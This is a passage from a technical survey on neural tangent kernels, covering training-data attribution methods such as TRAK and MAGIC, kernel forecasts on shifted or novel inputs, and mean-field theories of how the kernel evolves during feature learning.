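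τᵢ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i. The inverse matrix accounts for overlap between examples, as K⁻¹ does in kernel regression. TRAK averages these scores over several networks trained on random subsets, then sets the smallest scores to zero.

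The method uses trained networks to predict the outputs of networks that haven't been trained yet. To test these predictions, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. The predicted output for a half is the sum of its examples' scores, and the actual output is the average over the five networks. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the 100 halves, averaged over 2,000 test inputs. An LDS of 1 means that the method puts the halves in the right order, and 0 means no relationship. LDS doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size.

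The table gives the 2023 scores and, in brackets, the number of trained networks each method used. TracIn is an older method that sums the inner products of loss gradients at saved points in training. QNLI is a language task about whether a passage answers a question.

| Task and network | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-10 classes, ResNet-9 | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.056 (100) |
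| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) |

Datamodels can outscore TRAK if they use even more networks. TracIn's low scores are more relevant to the path kernel, because TracIn is a coarse version of Domingos's sum, applied to the loss. Like that sum, it doesn't correct for overlap between examples. When Park and colleagues removed the overlap matrix from TRAK, its score on the two-class task fell from 0.499 to 0.056.

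The choice of kernel also affects attribution scores. On CIFAR-10, kernels taken after one epoch scored 0.100, compared with 0.204 after five epochs and 0.308 after 25. Using only the last layer's activations scored 0.120, compared with 0.413 for the full kernel. Long had found that classifiers built on the last layer were usually almost as accurate as those built on the whole after kernel, so using only the last layer can preserve most of the accuracy and still make attribution much worse.

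A rank correlation of 0.271 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in rank between random halves. TRAK is more useful for finding the few examples that matter most. In a model that matches images with captions, removing the 400 examples TRAK scored highest for a given pair (less than 0.5% of the training set) reduced the similarity between image and caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours reduced it by 0.11.

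*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) explains this pattern theoretically. Linearizing the model causes substantial error, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error, but shortening the gradients too much can add a lot. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't apply to the networks in the table.

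### Kernel surrogates for a finished network

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, use the after kernel to explain a trained network. They fit a kernel classifier to the network's training set as a surrogate for the network. Each of the surrogate's outputs is a sum over training examples, with coefficients that don't depend on the new input, so the surrogate avoids the objection to Domingos's formula. However, it only approximates the network.

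To avoid computing the full kernel, Engel and colleagues add up the kernels of the individual class outputs and divide by the lengths of the gradients, so that the kernel's value for two identical inputs is always 1. They call the result the trace neural tangent kernel.

"Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks via Neural Tangent Kernel Surrogate Models" tests how closely a kernel surrogate matches the original network. It calculates the rank correlation, across test inputs, between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct class, and checks how often both make the same mistake. It reports that surrogates based on approximate tangent kernels correlate consistently with the original networks, including a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a BERT language model, and that the trace kernel is the most consistent.

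This is a better test than comparing accuracies, but a surrogate could still score well just by being confident on the same easy images as the network. In the surrogate's sum, as in the path kernel's, an example's share of an output doesn't measure the effect of removing that example from the training set.

### Differentiating through training

Instead of freezing the kernel, a method can follow it through training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight wᵢ in the loss, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is missing. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so the output of the trained network depends only on the list w. Writing this output as F(w), they use the approximation

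F(w) ≈ F(1) + Σᵢ (∂F/∂wᵢ) (wᵢ − 1)

where F(1) is the output with every example present. TRAK's expansion is linear in the network's weights, whereas this one is linear in the weights of the examples. The derivatives take every training step into account, so they include the effect of changes in the kernel. One set of derivatives also gives predictions for every possible subset, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out.

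MAGIC calculates the derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards through all of training. Storing the network at every step would take too much memory, so it uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that saves the network at some steps and reruns training to recover the others. For 1,024 steps, the algorithm could save on the order of 64 states and do the equivalent of about three training runs.

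When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, MAGIC's LDS for a ResNet-9 was 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For a Gemma-2B language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right absolute size.

The approximation became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because F isn't linear in w. The duplicated example shows how this can happen. Removing either copy hardly changes the output, so both derivatives are close to zero, and the approximation predicts that removing both copies would hardly change it either. But removing both would undo everything the network learned from that example.

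The method suits a single test input better than many, because each input needs its own backward pass, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training. One CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so the 2,000 test inputs that Park and colleagues used would take about 500 hours.

Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then the method can't measure the effect of data seen during those steps. In the image networks Fort and colleagues studied, the kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, so this workaround can leave out part of that period.

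Outputs are harder to trace over long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the calculation overflowed when applied to the full training run of a model with 86 million parameters. Limiting the size of the derivatives prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. For a model with 152 million parameters, windows of 100 steps from intermediate checkpoints gave an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99. Long runs are probably harder because the chain rule multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each step amplified a small change by 1%, 10,000 steps would amplify it by a factor of about 10⁴³, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

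### Frozen kernel or random variation?

Training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives different outputs, and no attribution method can predict that difference from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore split the expected squared error of a prediction into the squared difference between the prediction and the average output over seeds, and the variance of the output between seeds. A better method could reduce only the first. They didn't measure how large each part is, and the scores that Park and colleagues report don't separate them either, so the experiments give only a rough indication of their sizes.

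With the seed fixed, as in the MAGIC experiments, the second part is zero. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ranks, and 0.96 for about 92%. Nearly all of the existing methods' error in that test must therefore come from the methods themselves. TRAK's frozen kernel probably causes much of its error, but shortening the gradients adds some too. TRAK is also designed to predict the average response over seeds, which can differ from the response of the single network tested.

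Randomness matters much more when the seed varies. On the two-class task, TRAK scored 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and up to 0.516 with 100. Much of the error with a single network therefore came from features of that network, including its kernel, that averaging removes. Calculating scores from each network's kernel and then averaging them gave 0.499, whereas averaging the kernels first gave 0.120. Park and colleagues conclude that many kernel predictors describe the trained networks better than a single predictor with an average kernel.

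Randomness also limits the score any method can reach, because Park and colleagues averaged only five networks per half. If the variance between seeds were five times the variance between halves, averaging five networks would reduce the seed variance to match the variance between halves. Even a perfect prediction of the average output would then correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured one. The TRAK scores therefore understate how well the method predicts the average network, by an amount that depends on the task.

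The results with 1% of the data removed don't show how much each source contributes to the error when half is removed, because the assumption that effects add up becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging single-network predictions over many seeds gives a prediction for the average network. At least for small removals, comparing TRAK with such an average from MAGIC on the same subsets would directly measure how much error TRAK's approximations add once the variation between seeds is averaged out. Repeating the comparison without shortening the gradients would come closer to isolating the error from freezing the kernel.

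## Do kernel forecasts hold on inputs unlike the training data?

Nearly all the comparisons so far used test inputs from the same source as the training data. On inputs from elsewhere, a forecast relies on kernel values that fitting the training set does not test. Theory can predict the average error of kernel regression on such inputs, but the evidence on whether a trained network makes the same errors is mostly qualitative.

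### What decides the output far from the data

Without the initial output, kernel regression predicts Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with coefficients aᵢ that depend only on the training set. A new input x therefore affects the prediction only through its kernel values with the training inputs xᵢ.

Any kernel whose table has an inverse reproduces the training labels exactly, even if it describes the network badly. Near a training input, the kernel values are almost the same as that input's, so the forecast stays close to its label. Further away, fitting the training labels does not correct for errors in K(x, xᵢ). In the calculation with one training example, K(x, x₁) = 1 gave a forecast of 0.3. If the value were 1.5, the forecast would be 0.5, but the forecast at x₁ would still match its label exactly.

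A kernel can accurately forecast a network's outputs on inputs unlike the training data even when those outputs are wrong for the task. For example, suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no bias terms and a single number x as input is trained to output x, but only on positive inputs. Each hidden unit is active on either positive or negative inputs, depending on the sign of its weight, so the kernel between a positive and a negative input is zero. The kernel therefore forecasts that the output on −3 will stay at its initial value, although the correct output is −3. The network does behave this way, because the units active on negative inputs have zero gradients on every training example. With small steps, its output on negative inputs never changes, at any width.

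In the four-weight model, the initial kernel can be more accurate than the trained network. If the true coefficients are (0.4, 0.2), the kernel correctly predicts a true value of 0 on the orthogonal test input, but a network with very small starting weights outputs almost 0.5.

### Predicting the average error under a shift

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extends the eigenvalue theory of learning curves to test inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs. It assumes a fixed kernel and the same target function for training and test inputs. The forecaster also has to know both distributions and the target's coefficients vᵢ on the kernel's eigenfunctions φᵢ.

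The regression still learns a fraction Lᵢ of each eigenfunction, and these fractions depend only on the training distribution. The test distribution enters through the overlap matrix. Its entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs. When the two distributions are the same, Oᵢᵢ is 1 and all other entries are 0. In the notation used earlier for learning curves, and without label noise, the expected squared error is

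Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ (1 − Lᵢ)(1 − Lⱼ) vᵢvⱼ + [ Σᵢ Oᵢᵢ Lᵢ² / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) ] × Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

The first term is the part of the target that the regression has not learned, measured on the test inputs. The second comes from fitting the labels with the wrong eigenfunctions.

The second term can greatly increase the error when the inputs shift. The earlier kernel had one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, ten with 0.1 and a hundred with 0.01. With 15 examples and one of the middle ten as the target, the squared error was 0.35. If the hundred weakest eigenfunctions are ten times their usual size on the test inputs and the others keep theirs, the error rises to 2.23, although the target is no larger than before. The regression had mixed small amounts of the weak eigenfunctions into its answer, which added little error on inputs like the training data.

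A shift can also reduce the error if the regression is accurate on the new test inputs. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated both effects on 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They used the formula to choose how often each image appeared in the test, once to make the error low and once to make it high. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 3, with 2,000 units per layer, and ran regression with the corresponding tangent kernel. The average errors of both the networks and the kernel regression closely followed the theoretical curves.

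This is good evidence that the formula works, including for trained networks. But the shift was mild. The training and test distributions covered the same 1,000 images and differed only in how often each one appeared, so the test contained no unfamiliar kind of input. The networks' width also exceeded the number of images, which favours the lazy regime, the only regime in which Canatar and colleagues say their theory applies to networks. Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous.

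#### When the training inputs leave something out

The theory also covers training data that never varies in some direction. For a linear target and a linear kernel, the part of the target along that direction remains as error no matter how many training examples there are. Restricting the training inputs can still lower the error when data is scarce. Canatar and colleagues considered a target that depended on 60 directions, but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 examples, training on inputs that varied only along those 40 gave a lower error than training on inputs that varied along all 60.

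Nonlinear kernels can have trouble even when the training data determines the answer in principle. In another example, the inputs are single numbers, the kernel is a sum of N cosine waves, and the target is periodic. When the training inputs covered the whole test range, the regression recovered the target with about N examples. When they covered only part of it, recovering the target outside that part took far more examples (the paper gives both 250N and roughly 100N). On a short interval, some combinations of the waves are almost flat, so their eigenvalues are close to zero and the regression barely learns them. With Gaussian training inputs, which have no hard boundary, 4N examples were enough whether the distribution was narrow or wide.

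These are results about how well kernel regression generalizes. None of them compares the regression with a trained network outside the training range.

### ReLU networks along straight lines

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number c also multiplies its initial output and its tangent kernel values with the training inputs by c. The forecast therefore follows a straight line along any ray from the origin, even far from the training data. Bias terms act like an extra input coordinate fixed at 1, which matters less as the other coordinates grow.

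Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly the line straightens for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the lazy regime. They move outward from the origin in a direction v and compare the outputs at tv and (t + h)v. As t grows, the slope

[ f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ] / h

approaches a constant β_v, and reaching it to within ε takes a distance t of at most the order of 1/ε. The constant depends on the direction and on the training data.

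Suppose a network learns x² on inputs from −1 to 1 and continues beyond 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of x² at x = 1. At x = 3 it outputs 5, but the correct value is 9. By this theorem, such a network can match a target far from the data only if the target is nearly linear along every ray.

Xu and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way, with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range, and R² was always above 0.99 (1 means a perfect fit). The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, but they extrapolated linear targets well. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates well, which is linear along each ray from the origin.

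The straight lines are only weak support for the kernel as a forecaster. Every ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any ray, even if its kernel changed completely during training. Xu and colleagues stress that their result is about what happens close to the data, and their measurements do show that ordinary networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range, which the finite number of pieces doesn't explain. But R² only measures how straight the network's outputs are, not whether their slope matches the kernel's forecast. If the forecast has slope 2, the network has slope 1.8, and both equal 1 at x = 1, they differ by 0.4 at x = 3 and by 2 at x = 11. At x = 3, the forecast is 4 below the correct value of x² and the network is 4.4 below it, so the kernel predicts most of the network's error on the task. The gap between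 the forecast and the network keeps growing further out.

#### Which directions the training data must cover

Even for a linear target, correct extrapolation depends on the training inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that a lazy network with one hidden layer recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs include a connected region that contains a point in every direction from the origin. In d dimensions, 2d examples can be enough if they consist of d mutually orthogonal inputs and their negatives. The negatives matter because different units are active on the two sides of the origin, as in the network trained only on positive numbers.

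Ordinary linear regression needs only d examples, because it can't represent a function with different slopes on opposite sides of the origin. Normally trained networks also needed the wider coverage. Their errors were much larger when one coordinate was constant in the training data, or when some coordinates were always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the collection has no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

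A network's activation function affects its outputs far from the training data. In experiments, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target when the training range was wide enough, but they failed to extrapolate the other targets. With the activation z², a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic target, but a four-layer network didn't because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

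A network can predict well on inputs unlike its training data if the right nonlinear step is built into its architecture. To find shortest paths in a road network, a standard algorithm repeatedly adds each road's length to the distance already found for the town at its other end, then takes the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues proved a simplified case of this using a tangent kernel for graphs. They also found that trained networks with suitable architectures and training data predicted well on graphs of unseen sizes and structures. A kernel forecast for such inputs therefore has to use the kernel of the exact architecture, because a similar network's kernel might do equally well on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

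### A region left out of training

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, compared lazy and rich networks on a part of the input surface that neither had seen. Each input consists of two angles, given to the network as four numbers:

x = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂)

These inputs form a torus, a closed surface with one circle for each angle. Each angle is "on" in one half of its circle and "off" in the other, and the network must compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one angle is on. The researchers trained tanh networks with 100 hidden units on only part of the torus. They set the regime by the variance of the starting weights, with small weights giving the rich regime.

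The rich networks gave the right outputs in the missing region, but the lazy ones didn't. Brandon and colleagues show this with maps of the outputs and don't report accuracy as a number. They found the same difference for AND, which is 1 only if both angles are on.

The input weights may explain this. If the halves divide at 0 and 180 degrees, only the sines of the two angles matter, and the rich networks' weights on the cosines fell close to zero. The inputs (30°, 30°) and (150°, 30°), for example, have identical sines, so a network that ignores the cosines gives both the same output, and training on one is enough to get the other right. The two inputs are quite different under a rotation-invariant kernel, because their inner product is 0.5, compared with 2 for either input with itself.

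Brandon and colleagues also measured the participation ratio of the hidden activations, which is the effective number of directions in which they vary. Across ten random initializations, the ratio was lower in the rich networks than in the lazy ones, whose activations still varied in many directions, as they had before training.

This shows that a change of features can determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs, even when both kinds of network have learned the training region. It is weaker evidence about kernel forecasts, because the researchers didn't compute a tangent kernel. The lazy networks' failure also doesn't show what a rich network's own initial kernel would have forecast. Because tanh is nearly linear close to zero, networks with small starting weights begin with a different kernel from those with large ones.

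Feature learning doesn't always help when the input distribution shifts. Anguita and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2024 indicating that fine-tuning a whole pretrained network can give worse results on a new distribution than training only its output layer, even when it improves results on the original one. Training only the output layer keeps the features fixed, so it amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. Under such a shift, the fixed kernel could be more accurate than the fine-tuned network and therefore forecast that network's outputs poorly.

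### New combinations of familiar parts

A test input can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, like a pink elephant for someone who has seen elephants and pink things. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what kernel regression predicts for such inputs. They assume the kernel value of two inputs depends only on how many parts the inputs share. This holds for an infinitely wide network with random weights if the similarity between the network's input vectors also depends only on the number of shared parts.

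Take inputs with two parts. On a pair (a, b) that isn't in the training set, every training pair shares either one part with it or none. The forecast is therefore a constant plus a sum over the training pairs that contain a, plus a sum over those that contain b:

f(a, b) = constant + g₁(a) + g₂(b)

The kernel can fit any labels on the training pairs, but on new pairs it can only add up one value for each part.

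This rules out learning which things are equivalent. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the output should be +1 for a pair from the same group and −1 otherwise. From A = B and B = C, a person would infer that A = C. For the unseen pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C), the formula implies

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because both sides contain the same four part values. The correct outputs add up to 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so no kernel of this type can get all four pairs right, whatever it saw in training. Inferring an order, such as A > C from A > B and B > C, is possible because each item can have a value for its rank.

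#### A sum that comes out too small

Even when adding values is the right method, the kernel may add the wrong ones. Suppose each input is a pair of parts, each part is −1, 0 or 1, and the target is their sum. The training set is the five pairs that contain a 0. The kernel is 1 for identical pairs, 0.4 for pairs that share one part in the same position, and 0 for all others.

By symmetry, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same coefficient c, their negatives get −c, and (0, 0) gets 0. The output on (1, 0) is c − 0.4c, because (−1, 0) shares its second part and contributes −0.4c. This output must equal 1, so c is about 1.67. The new pair (1, 1) shares one part with (1, 0) and one with (0, 1), so its output is 2 × 0.4 × 1.67 ≈ 1.33 instead of 2.

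Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. The regression attributes part of each training label to the exact pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new. For a family of such addition tasks they derived the factor by which the forecast shrinks,

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values that appear in every possible combination during training. In this example S is 0.4, the kernel value for one shared part divided by the value for identical pairs. With p = 1, m is 2/3, as calculated. With p = 3 it rises to about 0.86. It doesn't matter whether the new pairs lie inside or outside the range of the training values.

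In very deep ReLU networks, the parts that two inputs share barely affect their kernel value, so S approaches zero and the regression becomes a look-up table for the training set. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe this limit, in which every pair of different inputs has the same kernel value.

#### A shortcut that fails on every new combination

Lippl and Stachenfeld also studied a task with a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in the first context, and the second feature determines it in the second. In principle, a kernel can solve this task by assigning values to context-feature pairs that appeared in training.

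In the hardest version, the training set omits every combination in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Two thirds of the remaining examples in the first context then belong to category 1, and two thirds of those in the second context to category 2, so guessing from the context alone is right for two thirds of the training examples but wrong for every omitted combination. The kernel regression got either all or none of the omitted combinations right, depending on how strongly the kernel represented the context.

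#### The same errors in trained networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then looked for these errors in networks they trained by ordinary backpropagation. Each input was a set of images placed side by side, with an image category for each part. They used convolutional networks on MNIST digits, and residual networks and vision transformers (which process an image as a series of patches) on CIFAR-10 photographs. The addition task had 20,000 training samples for the convolutional networks and 40,000 for the others. They repeated the experiments ten times with different assignments of categories to parts.

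On new combinations in the addition task, the networks' average outputs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as in the kernel theory. The factor was closer to 1 when there were more training combinations or the images were further apart. Greater distance made a convolutional network represent the two parts more separately. The effect of distance was much weaker in vision transformers. Whether the new values lay inside or outside the training range made no consistent difference, with one exception at p = 4. On the context task, the networks did worse than chance in the hardest version and better than chance in the two easier ones.

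A kernel that gets these tasks wrong can therefore still predict how networks will get them wrong. However, the forecast covers only the average output for each combination, not the output on each image, and Lippl and Stachenfeld describe the agreement as qualitative and give no bounds on its accuracy. They also didn't compute the tangent kernels of these networks. Their theory applies to a whole family of kernels, and its predictions concern the direction in which the factor should move. Kernels can solve both tasks by adding up values, so the experiments don't show whether a trained network would share the kernel's failure to infer that A = C, where feature learning could make the biggest difference.

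### Direct comparisons of outputs

A brief search found no study that compares a network's outputs with its tangent kernel's on individual inputs under distribution shift. The MNIST experiment by Canatar and colleagues comes closest, but it reports average errors, which don't show whether a network and its kernel make the same mistakes. The attribution scores don't fill this gap because they measure how outputs respond to changes in the training set.

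In 2018, Jacot and colleagues tested outputs between widely spaced training points by training networks on four points of the unit circle, with ten random starts at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000. Even at width 50, the mean and spread of the networks' outputs around the circle were close to the kernel theory's predictions. This is encouraging, but a two-dimensional task with four examples is about as favourable to the kernel as a test can be. The experiment also compared only the range of outputs across random starts, and did not test whether each network's initial kernel predicted that network's outputs.

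A less direct test uses the kernel's predictions of uncertainty. Networks trained from different random starts all fit the training labels, so they can disagree only on other inputs, and kernel theory predicts by how much. An algorithm can use these predictions to decide which unfamiliar options to try next. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested this on a sequential decision problem with architectures used in practice, and exploration based on kernel assumptions did only marginally better than a random baseline. This is a poor result for the kernel on unfamiliar inputs, but the score depends on the whole decision procedure and doesn't measure how far any single forecast was from the network's output.

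## Can theory forecast how the kernel will move?

The initial kernel does not depend on the labels, and the after kernel is only available once the network has trained. A better forecast would compute the learned kernel from the architecture, the training inputs and the labels, and use it to predict the outputs without training the network. Some theories do this for very wide networks that learn features. Their predictions have been accurate in small tests, but for deep networks the calculation soon takes more compute than training.

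### Dynamical mean-field theory

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, adapted dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. The method replaces many interacting parts, here the network's hidden units, with one typical part that responds to the average of all the others.

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and inputs with d coordinates:

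f(x) = (1/(γ₀N)) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(hⱼ(x)), where hⱼ(x) = wⱼ · x / √d

The initial weights are Gaussian with variance 1, and γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. Because γ₀ divides the output, it is the inverse of γ√N, which determined the regime in Geiger and colleagues' experiments. Training is lazy when γ₀ is near zero and rich when γ₀ is large. The learning rate is γ₀²N, so the initial speed of learning doesn't depend on γ₀ or N.

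Write eᵢ for the remaining error yᵢ − f(xᵢ). Gradient descent then changes unit j at the rates

daⱼ/dt = γ₀ Σᵢ eᵢ σ(hⱼ(xᵢ))

dhⱼ(x)/dt = γ₀ Σᵢ eᵢ aⱼ σ′(hⱼ(xᵢ)) (x · xᵢ)/d

Neither equation contains any other unit, so the units influence one another only through the errors, which are the same for all of them. If we knew how the errors would change over time, we could follow each unit separately from its random initialization.

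The tangent kernel is still an average over the units, with one term from the output weights and one from the input weights. An average over very many independent units has almost no randomness, so at infinite width Kₜ is deterministic at every moment, even though it changes during training. The errors follow from the kernel, so they and the output on any input are deterministic too. Only the individual units remain random. Their activations start out Gaussian and become lopsided and heavy-tailed when feature learning is strong.

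The errors determine how the units move, the units determine the kernel, and the kernel determines the errors. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve this circular problem by repetition:

1. Guess how the kernel changes over time, for example that it doesn't change at all.
2. Use that kernel to compute the errors throughout training.
3. Draw many random units and follow each one under those errors.
4. Average over the units to get a new kernel for every moment, and return to step 2 until the kernel stops changing.

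Forecasting the output on a new input x also requires tracking hⱼ(x). The errors depend on the labels, so the kernel can depend on the labels too, even though nobody has trained a network.

With one hidden layer, however, the calculation is very close to training a network. If it uses the same 1,000 random units in every round, its final result is exactly what a network of those units would output after training, minus that network's initial output. The theory explains why wide networks should agree with one another, but at this depth it saves little work over training a moderately wide network.

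### A kernel worked out by hand

In one case, we can solve the equations without drawing any units. Let σ(h) = h, so that the network is linear, and let the training inputs be orthogonal with x · x = d. If the labels form a column of length s, the errors always point along that column. Write e for their length and h for the component of a unit's activations along the labels. Each unit then follows

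da/dt = γ₀ e h and dh/dt = γ₀ e a

Let u be γ₀ times the error accumulated so far in training. The averages of a² and h² over random starts both grow from 1 to cosh(2u). The output along the labels is the average of ah, divided by γ₀, which equals sinh(2u)/γ₀. Training ends when this output equals s, so sinh(2u) = γ₀s and the final averages of a² and h² are both √(1 + γ₀²s²), as Bordelon and Pehlevan found.

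The kernel along the labels is the sum of these two averages, where h² comes from the output weights and a² from the input weights. Along any other pattern, the activations keep their initial variance of 1, and only a² grows. For s = 1, this gives the following values.

| γ₀ | Final kernel along the labels | Along other patterns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 1.17 |
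| 3 | 6.32 | 4.16 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 11.0 | 1.82 |

As γ₀ grows, the ratio approaches 2, the value silent alignment produces from small starting weights. The learned kernel can therefore be forecast before training, but doing so doesn't improve the forecast of the outputs, because a linear network's initial kernel already leads to the right function.

### Deeper networks

With more than one hidden layer, the random starting weights between two layers carry both activations forward and error signals back, so a unit's activation comes to depend on its own past. The calculation must then track kernels between activations at every pair of times, as well as terms that link the forward and backward signals.

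Bordelon and Pehlevan's solver typically needed about 15 rounds for a network with three hidden layers. They tested it on a tanh network with 2,500 units per layer, trained on 10 CIFAR-10 images. The theory correctly predicted the distributions of activations and the final kernels of the hidden layers. When they varied the width, the kernels matched the theory almost perfectly at about 500 units or more. The theory therefore forecast how the kernels would change, although the training set was tiny.

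They also tested approximations that need less computation, using a linear network with five hidden layers, 1,000 units per layer and 100 inputs. One, which treats the forward and backward weights as independent, underestimated how much the kernels changed. Another starts from the lazy solution and adds the leading correction for feature learning. That correction is of order Lγ₀² relative to the kernel, where L is the number of hidden layers. For L = 5, this is about 0.05 when γ₀ = 0.1 but about 5 when γ₀ = 1, so the correction, which is assumed to be small, is larger than the kernel itself. Only the full theory remained accurate over a wide range of γ₀.

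The theory also covers convolutional networks, momentum and discrete training steps. At γ₀ = 1, it gives the same feature-learning limit that Yang and Hu derived. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation isn't fully rigorous.

### Weight decay and the adapted kernel

A full history of the kernel is enough to forecast the outputs, but a single kernel that works in the regression formula would be more convenient. The after kernel doesn't generally work in the formula, but with weight decay it works exactly for a large class of networks.

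These are the networks for which θ · ∇f(x) = q f(x), such as ReLU networks with q layers and no bias terms. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights at the rate λθ, so it lowers the output at the rate λq f(x). With a learning rate of 1, the output therefore changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) − λq f(x)

When the weights come to rest, the left side is zero. Solving for f gives

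f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λqI)⁻¹ y

where K and k(x) now contain values of the after kernel. This holds however much the kernel has changed, and the derivation doesn't depend on width. Width matters only for computing the after kernel in advance.

The four-weight model, for which q = 2, shows the effect. Without weight decay, at α² = 0.05, its output on the test input was 0.171, and the after kernel's prediction was too high. With weight decay of λ = 0.04, all the weights except u₁ eventually shrink to zero, and the network and the regression formula both give 0.495. Weight decay makes the two agree, but it also nearly triples the network's output. The network fits the label within about two units of time but needs around a hundred to lose the influence of its starting weights.

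Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) built a predictor from this result in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*. They use mean-field theory to compute an infinitely wide network's after kernel, which they call the adaptive neural tangent kernel, and put it into the formula.

To check the formula, they trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes and compared its test outputs with those of kernel regression. Regression using the kernel at the end of training matched the network well with weight decay, but not without it. In another test, they computed the adapted kernel from theory for γ₀ = 0.3 and various training set sizes. The predicted test losses were close to those of the trained networks and lower than the lazy kernel's, except over a narrow range of small training sets, where feature learning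 led to overfitting. The theory also closely matched the training of two-layer convolutional networks on up to 1,000 images.

The condition that the weights have stopped changing doesn't determine the final kernel. Lauditi and colleagues show that different distributions of activations can satisfy it, and which one the network reaches depends on its starting weights and training history. The solver therefore has to follow all of training, even though the final formula contains only one kernel.

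Strong weight decay can also prevent learning. For a two-layer ReLU network trained on one example with label 1 and an input scaled so that x · x = d, the final output is 1 − λ/γ₀ when γ₀ is larger than λ, and 0 otherwise. In the lazy limit, any fixed amount of weight decay eventually reduces the output to zero. The initial kernel can't forecast such a network's final output, even if it describes early training well.

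### The Bayesian version

Following a network through training takes a lot of computation. A Bayesian calculation avoids this by treating the trained network as a random draw from the networks compatible with the labels, where networks whose weights were more probable before training are more likely to be drawn. Gradient descent with weight decay and added noise produces such draws if it runs long enough, regardless of the path training took.

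*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) shows how the labels change the kernel in this setting. Before conditioning on the labels, a finite-width network behaves like a mixture of Gaussian processes, each with its own kernel. The variance between these kernels is inversely proportional to the width. Conditioning gives more weight to the kernels under which the labels are more probable.

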